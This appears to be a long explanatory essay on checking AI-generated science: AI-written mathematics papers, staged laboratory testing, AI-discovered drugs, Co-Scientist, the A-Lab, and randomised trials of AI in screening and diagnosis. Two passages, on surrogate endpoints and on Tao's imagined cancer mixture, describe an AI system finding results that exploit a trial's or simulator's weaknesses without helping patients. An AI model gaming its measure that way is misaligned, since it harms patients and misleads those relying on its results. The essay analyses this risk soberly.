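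Heegner's case is only a weak reason to be cautious about dismissing Mochizuki. Many more experts have studied Mochizuki's proof than studied Heegner's, some of them with Mochizuki's help, and none has supplied the missing step in a form that the others accept. Mathematicians can decline to build on the proof without declaring it false, as Project LANA has done.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

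On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compared the objection to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange identities. The comparison is fair as a defence of unrequested discoveries, but Hardy had only about 120 formulas to assess, most of them a line or two long.

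Twelve referees spent four years on Hales's proof. If each of the 722 papers needed only one month of one expert's time, checking them all would take 60 years of work. Lean can do much of this checking, but not all. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In November nobody had yet systematically confirmed what the rest of the code establishes, although the post gives no reason to expect problems.

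Few errors have been found so far. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error in one of the three papers invalidated the other two, which depended on it. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Together these are 2.4% of the papers, but this counts only errors found in the first four days. OpenAI also gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the papers cover only those on which OpenAI reported progress. We can therefore infer little from the error rate about what the model would claim on the other problems if someone insisted on an answer.

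OPERA took five months to find its fault, while OpenAI took a day to withdraw the three papers. But other people can build on a new result just as quickly. Woit describes a physics paper, written almost entirely by AI, that drew conclusions from a mathematical result posted online less than 15 hours earlier. He judged the paper worthless but not obviously different from many others in the field.

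AI models weaken one of Hardy's arguments. In 1913 he could dismiss fraud because so few people could have invented such convincing formulas. An AI model can produce thousands of convincing formulas, and it can be sincere about all of them and still wrong about many. The originality of a claim, or the effort that seems to have gone into it, is therefore weaker evidence than it was then.

A model also has no career to lose. Human scientists risk disgrace if they announce a false claim, which gives them a reason to check it first, so an announcement is some evidence that they did. The same risk can make people slow to admit mistakes, and other physicists may have learned from the resignations at OPERA to keep anomalies to themselves. A model has no such reason to hold back an anomaly or defend an old claim. But the company that runs it has a reputation and a product to protect, and it decides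 what to publish. In the chip-placement dispute, outsiders had trouble checking the system because of what Google withheld, however sincere its researchers were.

People can question an AI claimant almost without limit, which is its greatest advantage. Scholze and Stix had a week to question Mochizuki. A mathematician with access to a model could ask it to expand every step of a proof, test special cases and derive the result again in a new conversation, where it cannot see its first attempt. She could also choose the problems used to check its reliability, which Hardy could not do, by giving it a random sample of solved problems from the same field.

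She would learn little from even a perfect score about a step unlike any of those problems, and a model that gets a concept wrong may repeat the mistake in every conversation. She also needs access to the model that made the claim. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten of the results. In October the model was not open to the public, though OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was working to release it. An outside mathematician who got stuck on one of the papers that month could not question the model, whereas Scholze and Stix could go to Kyoto and ask the author.

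## How should testing be staged when ideas outnumber experiments?

Mathematicians can check many AI-written proofs with a computer, but a biologist who gets a hundred hypotheses from an AI model has to test them in a laboratory, where cells take days to grow and every experiment costs money.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this problem in 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they spent most of that time on more research. Testing has not kept up, and Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the researchers had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments.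 Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

These figures are self-reported, and the researchers came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also can't show that AI caused the backlogs. Google, which sells AI tools to scientists, has an interest in the results, and 15 of the report's 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind. A backlog is a less flattering finding than a time saving, but it supports the argument in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) for more public spending on laboratories.

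Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study did not look at the quality of the untested hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality matters at least as much as their number, because the best way to test 1,000 ideas depends on whether half or one in twenty of them are true.

### A cheap test before an expensive one

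Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 5% are true. A $1,000 test passes 90% of true ideas and 20% of false ones. A $50,000 test passes 90% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. The laboratory gives every idea the cheap test and gives the expensive test only to those that pass:

| | True ideas left | False ideas left | Share true | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% | |
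| After the cheap test | 45 | 190 | 19% | $1 million |
| After the expensive test | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% | $11.75 million |

Staged testing costs $12.75 million and leaves about 50 ideas, 81% of them true. Giving all 1,000 ideas the expensive test would cost $50 million, and only 49% of the survivors would be true, because 47.5 false ideas would pass along with 45 true ones.

The cheap test rejects some true ideas. Without it, the laboratory would find 4.5 more true ideas but spend another $37.25 million, or about $8.3 million for each. Skipping the cheap test could make sense if a true idea were worth much more than that and there were only 1,000 ideas to test. When ideas are plentiful, the laboratory can replace the true ideas it loses by testing more. With $50 million, it could run the cheap test on about 3,900 ideas of the same quality, run the expensive test on those that pass, and find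 about 159 true ones, compared with 45 if it used only the expensive test.

If the laboratory can run only 100 expensive tests, it has to choose 100 of the 235 ideas that passed the cheap one. Choosing at random, it would test about 19 true ideas and confirm 17. If it instead made the cheap test strict enough to pass only 60% of true ideas and 5% of false ones, 30 true ideas and 47.5 false ones would go forward, and the laboratory could test them all and confirm 27 true ideas. A laboratory with fixed capacity should therefore make its cheap test stricter as its backlog grows.

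All these figures assume that the two tests make independent mistakes. Passing the cheap test then multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 4.5 (90%/20%), and passing the expensive test multiplies them by 18 (90%/5%), raising them from 1:19 to 81:19. But if the cheap test is a computer simulation and the expensive one is an experiment on cells, a drug that the liver would quickly destroy could pass both, because neither test includes a liver. If half the false ideas that pass the first test also pass the second, 95 false ideas survive instead of 9.5, and only 30% of the survivors are true. The laboratory would have spent the same money and would still believe that 81% were true.

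The 5% error rate can therefore be misleading if it comes from tests on ordinary false ideas, because the false ideas that reach the second stage looked good enough to pass the first. The laboratory should measure the second test's error rate on that group, for example by following some of the ideas that passed the first stage until it knows whether they were true.

### What does each phase of a drug trial test?

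Drug developers have staged their tests for decades. A new drug goes through laboratory and animal studies, and then through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives pass rates that it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An analysis by the trade group BIO of trials between 2011 and 2020 found different ones:

| Phase | People | What it tests | Drugs that move on (FDA) | Drugs that move on (BIO) |
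|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | About 70% | 52% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs that the drug works, and side effects | About 33% | 29% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Whether it works better than the alternative, and is safe in more people | 25–30% | 58% |

The two sources differ most on phase 3. Multiplied together, the FDA's rates imply that about 6–7% of drugs that start phase 1 get through all three phases. In BIO's analysis, about 9% did, and 7.9% won FDA approval.

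These drugs had all looked promising in cells and animals, but more than nine in ten still failed. Some failed for commercial reasons, but many did not work well enough in patients. Cells and mice can both respond to a drug in ways that people don't, so passing both tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 or phase 2 trials. In phase 1, 21 of 24 (88%) succeeded, well above the usual rate. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so this may mean that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates, but it doesn't show that the molecules treat the disease. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so this result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs being better than others, worse or the same.

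Some of the early candidates failed. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, went no further than phase 1. BEN-2293, an eczema cream, did no better than a placebo in phase 2a in 2023. Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, had a more encouraging result in 2025. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the target and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. Only 18 patients received that dose, so a larger trial could find a much smaller effect.

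According to AIAIAI.FYI, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in phase 3 trials in 2025 and is due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Approval would be a debatable success for AI, because Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning, since developers may use AI to choose a target, design a molecule or predict how it will behave. Success at one of these steps provides little evidence about the others.

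### When the measurement improves and the patient doesn't

The rentosertib trial measured breathing, although patients most want to live longer. Breathing was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers use surrogates because they give an answer sooner and with fewer patients. A trial might take years to show whether a drug extends life, but only weeks to show whether it improves breathing.

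A treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome that the surrogate is meant to predict. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in 1,498 patients whose irregular beats had become less frequent with treatment. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

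Something similar happened with torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug. In a trial with about 15,000 people, it raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006, when more people were dying on the drug than without it (93 against 59 in the final count). Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, an effect the cholesterol measurements could not detect.

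In both cases the surrogate predicted the outcome among untreated patients. That isn't enough, because a drug can change the surrogate without changing whatever makes it a good predictor, and can do harm in some other way. Earlier trials give better evidence. If treatments that improved the surrogate more also saved more lives, the surrogate is probably useful for similar treatments. But an AI-designed drug that works in a new way may not resemble any treatment in those trials. If developers also trained the AI system to improve the surrogate, it will tend to find drugs that do so whether or not they help patients, much as a search against a simulator finds designs that exploit the simulator's mistakes.

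It can still be right to act on a surrogate. In the 1990s regulators began approving HIV drugs because they reduced the amount of virus in the blood, without waiting to count deaths, and the drugs turned out to save lives. Many people would have died if regulators had waited. Cancer researchers often face the same choice. *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* (Gardner, 2026) reports that ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, delayed the growth of the disease compared with the standard drug Keytruda when each was combined with chemotherapy. It is still unclear whether ivonescimab helps patients live longer. A regulator could approve such a drug provisionally and require the company to keep counting deaths, but it would have to be willing to withdraw approval. The FDA provisionally approved bevacizumab for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed the disease, then withdrew that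 approval in 2011 after further trials found no improvement in survival.

### How well did Co-Scientist's ideas test?

Most AI-generated hypotheses are still at an earlier stage than these drugs. Co-Scientist is a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its two best-known successes are in biology.

Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates from his knowledge of the literature, and Co-Scientist picked three. Peltz tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of his picks helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration.

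Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of the expert's two did, which is very little evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If the same five drugs had been divided at random, Co-Scientist would have had both of the working ones 30% of the time. These are also laboratory results, and most candidate drugs fail at a later stage. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that drugs of this kind were already well known to reduce fibrosis. If he is right, Co-Scientist found good candidates in the literature, which is useful, but did not discover anything new about fibrosis.

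The second case concerns how a family of DNA fragments spreads between species of bacteria, sometimes carrying antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working this out. They found that the fragments acquire tails from different viruses and use them to get into new hosts. Before they published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was the one his team had reached. He wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

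But Co-Scientist had access to much of the earlier work. In 2023 the team had published a paper showing that these fragments take tails from viruses, and Penadés gave it to the system with his question. The remaining step was to realise that the fragments could use tails from viruses that infect other species, which the researchers had assumed for years was impossible. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system put them together.

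That is still an impressive result. Scientists often fail to connect published facts, and a correct suggestion at the start might have saved the team years. But without the team's experiments, nobody could have known that the first explanation on the list was right and the second was not. Penadés thought the other four also made sense, and his team began working on one that they had never considered.

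It is also a single problem, and unusually favourable for a test because somebody already knew the answer. A better test would collect a few hundred unpublished results from many laboratories, give the system only what was public before each project began, and count how often it ranked the right explanation first. This would distinguish prediction from recall and give a success rate that a laboratory with a new question could use.

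### Did the A-Lab make new materials?

Automated laboratories are the most obvious way to reduce a backlog. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days. The targets came from databases of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and X-ray measurements showed what had formed.

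A powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software checked whether each powder's pattern matched the one predicted for the target material.

In 2024 a group including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found that the automated analysis was often poor and accepted matches an experienced chemist would have rejected. They also thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds. The predictions placed each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random, and the result may be a well-known mixture instead of a new compound.

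Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better than the software had. Neither point answers the objection about novelty. The A-Lab's robots made many of the intended powders with little human help, which was an achievement in automation, but the published evidence favours the critics on whether those powders were new materials.

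The A-Lab's prediction and measurement stages both used the same idealised crystals, so they were less independent than they looked. When the prediction wrongly left out disorder, the measurement software searched for the ordered material and could mistake a disordered one for it. False ideas that passed the first test were therefore more likely to pass the second. With little extra work, an expert could have analysed a random sample of the 41 successes by hand before publication. If most of the 41 were known compounds, even a sample of five would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

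Automation will also help some fields more than others. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that current systems can mostly automate certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Even where robots can do the work, they can't make cells grow faster.

### Where are the failures?

Readers hear about AI successes on liver fibrosis and antibiotic resistance, but not about the problems on which an AI system produced nothing useful. Suppose 200 laboratories each try a system on one problem, and it succeeds 2% of the time. Four laboratories publish a success, and the other 196 have nothing to publish. All four reports are true, but someone who reads only them would get the impression that the system always works.

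Something like this happened with the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Terence Tao said that AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of them, which looked amazing on social media. Systematic attempts at the whole collection solved any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. That was before the autumn of 2026, and AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. OpenAI's October release reported progress on about 9% of the problems the model had tried. The two rates cover different problems, so they aren't directly comparable, but each is more useful than a list of successes.

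Tao has since called for reports that include failures and the cost of computing, according to a Chinese account of one of his lectures (文婷, 2026, *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至*). He illustrated the problem with a well-known picture of bullet holes on bombers that had returned from missions in the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that armour belonged where these bombers had no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back.

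Biology has the same gap in its records. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". To judge a success, a reader needs to know how many ideas the system proposed, how many of them researchers chose to test, and how many worked. Peltz's experiment is small, but it has all three numbers. If Co-Scientist had proposed 300 drugs and Peltz had picked the best three, the same result would have been evidence of his judgment as well as the system's.

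Laboratories have a practical reason to record failures too. They need the base rate of success to decide which tests are worth running, and they can't calculate it from successes alone.

### How should a laboratory choose what to test?

Once the hopeless ideas are gone, a laboratory may still have more good ones than it can test. It could begin with those most likely to succeed. Here are two experiments that each cost $50,000:

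| | Chance of success | Value of a success | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small improvement to a known drug | 60% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Drug that works in a new way | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |

The small improvement is thirty times as likely to succeed, but the new drug is worth more than three times as much on average. A conformal shortlist, which limits the share of false candidates, would probably include the small improvement and leave out the new drug. Such a shortlist is the right choice for a company that wants a reliable list, but a poor way to look for important discoveries.

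Scientists often have good reasons to prefer the safer experiment. Someone who can make only five attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 10% chance of any success, and five failures may end their career. A funder that pays for 200 such attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success, if the outcomes are independent. So funders are better placed than individual scientists to take these risks, provided they don't punish scientists whose experiments fail.

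AI may be making the problem worse. Gamble reports that about half of the researchers in the Google and MIT survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, even though a majority also said it had broadened research and made it more ambitious. Codreanu thinks AI could help to rank hypotheses by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each should get. AI also influences which ideas people consider. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists by OpenAI researchers, found that people exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate. If many laboratories ask similar models, their backlogs may fill with similar ideas, and the 200 attempts will no longer be independent.

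An experiment can also be worth running for what it shows about other ideas. Suppose 40 ideas in a laboratory's backlog all rest on the assumption that a certain protein causes a disease, and each would cost $50,000 to test. The laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that the assumption is wrong, and could find out with a $200,000 experiment. If it is wrong, the laboratory avoids $2 million of useless tests, so the experiment saves $1 million on average, five times its cost.

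We learn more from an experiment when its result is uncertain beforehand. If everyone is 99% sure that a drug will fail, we learn almost nothing from a failure, so the experiment is worth running only if a success would be very valuable. We also learn more when we can interpret a failure. When laboratories failed to reproduce cold fusion, nobody could tell whether the effect was absent or the palladium was bad. In a drug experiment, also testing a drug that is known to work can help avoid this problem. If the known drug fails too, something is wrong with the experiment.

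Finally, a laboratory should test a few randomly chosen ideas from those its AI system ranked low. If it tests only the top-ranked ideas, it will never find out whether the system is rejecting good ones. Spending a tenth of the budget on low-ranked ideas would slow the search slightly, but it would show the laboratory how much it can rely on the ranking when spending the rest.

### Would you take a cure that nobody understands?

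Staged testing can, in principle, take an idea from a computer to a patient without anyone learning why it works. In an October 2026 lecture at Caltech, which he introduces in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), Tao asked the audience to imagine such a case. In 文婷's account, somebody asks an advanced AI system for a cancer treatment that will pass a phase 3 trial. After an enormous amount of computing, the system returns a mixture of unknown chemicals. Its model predicts that the mixture will kill cancer cells, Lean verifies the mathematics, and the mixture passes the trial. Nobody knows how the system found the mixture, or whether it is a real treatment or passed because of a weakness in the trial. Before being injected with it, a patient would probably want at least one cancer expert to understand how it works, or one mathematician to follow the reasoning.

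How worrying this is depends on what the trial measured. If it counted tumours that shrank, the system could have found a mixture that shrinks tumours but damages the heart. A harmful treatment would be much less likely to pass a trial that randomly assigned patients and counted deaths over five years, since keeping patients alive that long is what they wanted. Lean would add little in either case, because it can verify only that a conclusion follows from the system's model of cancer, and the model may be wrong.

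*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) reports that critics responded that of course a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment. I agree as far as the patient's own choice is concerned, because someone with months to live has little to lose.

They are right about that patient. By the rule p > L/(G + L), a small possible loss and a large possible gain justify acting even on weak evidence, and a successful phase 3 trial is strong evidence. The answer could be different for healthy people. If none of 3,000 treated people suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. A dying patient can ignore a risk of that size, but if ten million healthy people took the mixture to prevent cancer, it could harm 10,000 of them.

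Doctors have long used treatments before anyone could explain them. They prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Explanations can also mislead. Doctors had a convincing account of why suppressing irregular heartbeats should save lives, but a trial showed that the drugs they used to do it were killing people. When a good trial and a good explanation disagree about the patients in the trial, the trial is the better guide.

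An explanation is more useful for patients who were not in the trial. Someone who knows how the mixture works can predict which other medicines might interfere with it, or whether it is likely to harm people with weak kidneys. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Henry Cohn (2026) makes a broader version of this argument about mathematics. He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to ask. The person who asked Tao's imaginary system for a treatment that passes a trial may have asked for the wrong thing, since patients need a treatment that works.

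Hullman thinks defenders of understanding lose the argument when they treat it as a state of mind, because a state of mind looks optional next to a cure. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. She uses "accountability" to mean being answerable for a claim, which includes being able to describe what it rests on and answer challenges to it. If a paper's authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail.

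Her opponents ask why this should matter once verification is solved. They have a strong case for a theorem that Lean has checked, as long as the formal statement is the one people care about, but no trial verifies a treatment as completely. They could also reply that a company can be answerable for a drug it doesn't understand, since it can monitor patients, pay compensation and withdraw the drug. An honest AI system could even answer questions about its reasoning, although those answers would also need testing.

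But suppose some patients develop heart failure in the third year. If nobody knows which chemical in the mixture is responsible, or who is at risk, the company may have to choose between leaving everyone on the treatment and withdrawing it from patients who need it to stay alive. A regulator could reasonably approve the mixture for patients with no other options, and require the company to follow them for years and pay for research into how it works. Approval for healthy people could reasonably wait for the results of that research.

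## How should AI diagnoses be used when the decision cannot wait?

A doctor whose patient has fever, confusion and seizures must choose a treatment today. An AI system has diagnosed autoimmune encephalitis, but the antibody test takes ten days, so she cannot confirm the diagnosis before choosing. Her hospital can, however, find out whether patients do better when their doctors consult the system.

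The hospital can test whether the AI system helps patients, without establishing which diagnoses were right, by running a randomised trial much like a late-phase drug trial. It randomly assigns patients to usual care or to usual care plus the system, and some months later counts the deaths and disabilities in each group. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if the trial is large, a clear difference in outcomes probably comes from the system.

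Suppose 10% of patients die or become disabled with usual care, and 8% with the system. The doctor then has a good reason to consult it, but the result is an average. The system may have saved two patients in every hundred and harmed none, or saved five and harmed three. An average can also hide a small group that does badly. If 99% of patients gain one percentage point and the remaining 1%, who have a rare disease, lose thirty, the average gain will still be about 0.7 points. The result also applies to the version of the system that the hospital tested, used by similar doctors on similar patients.

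### What did the Swedish breast-screening trial find?

MASAI, the largest trial of AI in cancer screening, took place at four sites in southwest Sweden. European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram, and the pairs still miss some cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. The system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas.

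*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, meaning cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

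| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

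Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not clearly increase. The main question was whether fewer readings would let more cancers through. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met that standard.

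ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the 12% as an established reduction. It is not one, because chance could easily explain a difference between 82 and 93. An expert panel made the same point in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, the other 65, apart from chance, must be cancers that would have been found later or would never have caused trouble. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, which suggests that many were worth finding. The next screening rounds will help settle this,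 because the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI mainly found them early. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

A woman with a clear result from AI-supported screening can't know that it is right. In the MASAI trial, about one woman in 650 in the AI group developed an interval cancer. If she resembles the women in the trial, her risk is probably similar, and ordinary screening would probably not have served her much better. But as ecancer notes, the trial tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and did not record the women's ethnicity.

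### Do language models help patients?

Marking a suspicious area on an image is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient. The best test of a language model in ordinary clinics so far comes from Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training provide much of the primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues studied a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics around Nairobi. As an officer typed notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o checked them in the background and flagged possible mistakes. The researchers randomised 103 officers instead of individual patients because officers would apply what they learned from the tool to later patients too.

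The trial did not show that the tool helped patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The tool did improve what officers wrote. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study without randomisation, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors at clinics in the same network. But only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Agweyu and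 colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

An AI tool can help a few patients even when a study finds no effect on average. Njeri, a clinical officer, told WNYC in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that AI Consult led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

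Officers also ignored much of the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the officers' choice was justified only 28% of the time. The trial measured the effect of offering advice, which may be much smaller than the effect of following it. GPT-4o was much less capable than the best models by the time the results appeared.

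Two rheumatology trials suggest that how much a language model helps depends on who uses it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union, saved time in a trial but did not make diagnoses more accurate.

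### Why do doctors with AI do worse than AI alone?

Three trials gave doctors written cases with known answers and also tested the model alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) let 50 doctors use GPT-4 as they liked. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 doctors a version that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and listed the disagreements. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) showed doctors GPT-5's suggestions on difficult kidney cases.

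| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, GPT-4 used freely | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General medicine, structured comparison | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 suggestions | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored answers differently, so the rows aren't comparable. In the second trial, the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone could be due to chance. Still, doctors with AI didn't score higher than the AI alone in any trial. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which also found that teams of clinicians and AI beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

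In the kidney trial, doctors lost the most accuracy by rejecting good advice. They corrected their answers in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. When they were right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in only one of 69 cases.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the errors behind this pattern. In its experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

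Agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems, as it is between two models with correlated errors. A radiologist who makes both mistakes will be too confident when the system repeats what she already knows, and may not change her mind enough when it detects something she missed.

Other experiments have found too much trust instead. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from 82% to 46%. The experiment was designed to test this weakness. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than in normal use. In another study, ten readers found 71% of certain cancers unaided, but only 39% when using an AI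 system that failed to mark those cancers.

These findings are compatible. The kidney doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may make people slow to give up a mistake but also protects right answers. A radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion along with the image has not formed her own answer first.

The order in which the doctor and the AI answer also affects the AI. In a sample of cases from Everett and colleagues, the model's list of diagnoses included all of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it was given the doctor's answer first, and in 3% when it was not. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her own view but not show it to the model until it has answered.

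Sánchez suggests another reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the distinction between answers that are easy and hard to check.

### Dividing the cases

If doctors are bad at combining AI advice with their own judgment, a hospital can assign each case to either a doctor or the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this is usually best unless radiologists can learn to weigh the advice properly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, one of those researchers, to have AI read the cases in which it is confident and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

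Here is how this could work for 1,000 X-rays:

| | X-rays | AI is right | Doctors are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is confident | 700 | 98% | 90% |
| AI is unsure | 300 | 75% | 85% |

The AI alone would be right about 911 X-rays and the doctors alone about 885. If each reads the group it is better at, together they will be right about 941.

Real gains have been smaller. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that 159 radiologists had already assessed, and assigned each one to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with AI. With radiologists' time counted as free, this improved the average score by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single arrangement for every X-ray. Once their time was expensive enough, leaving every X-ray to the AI was best.

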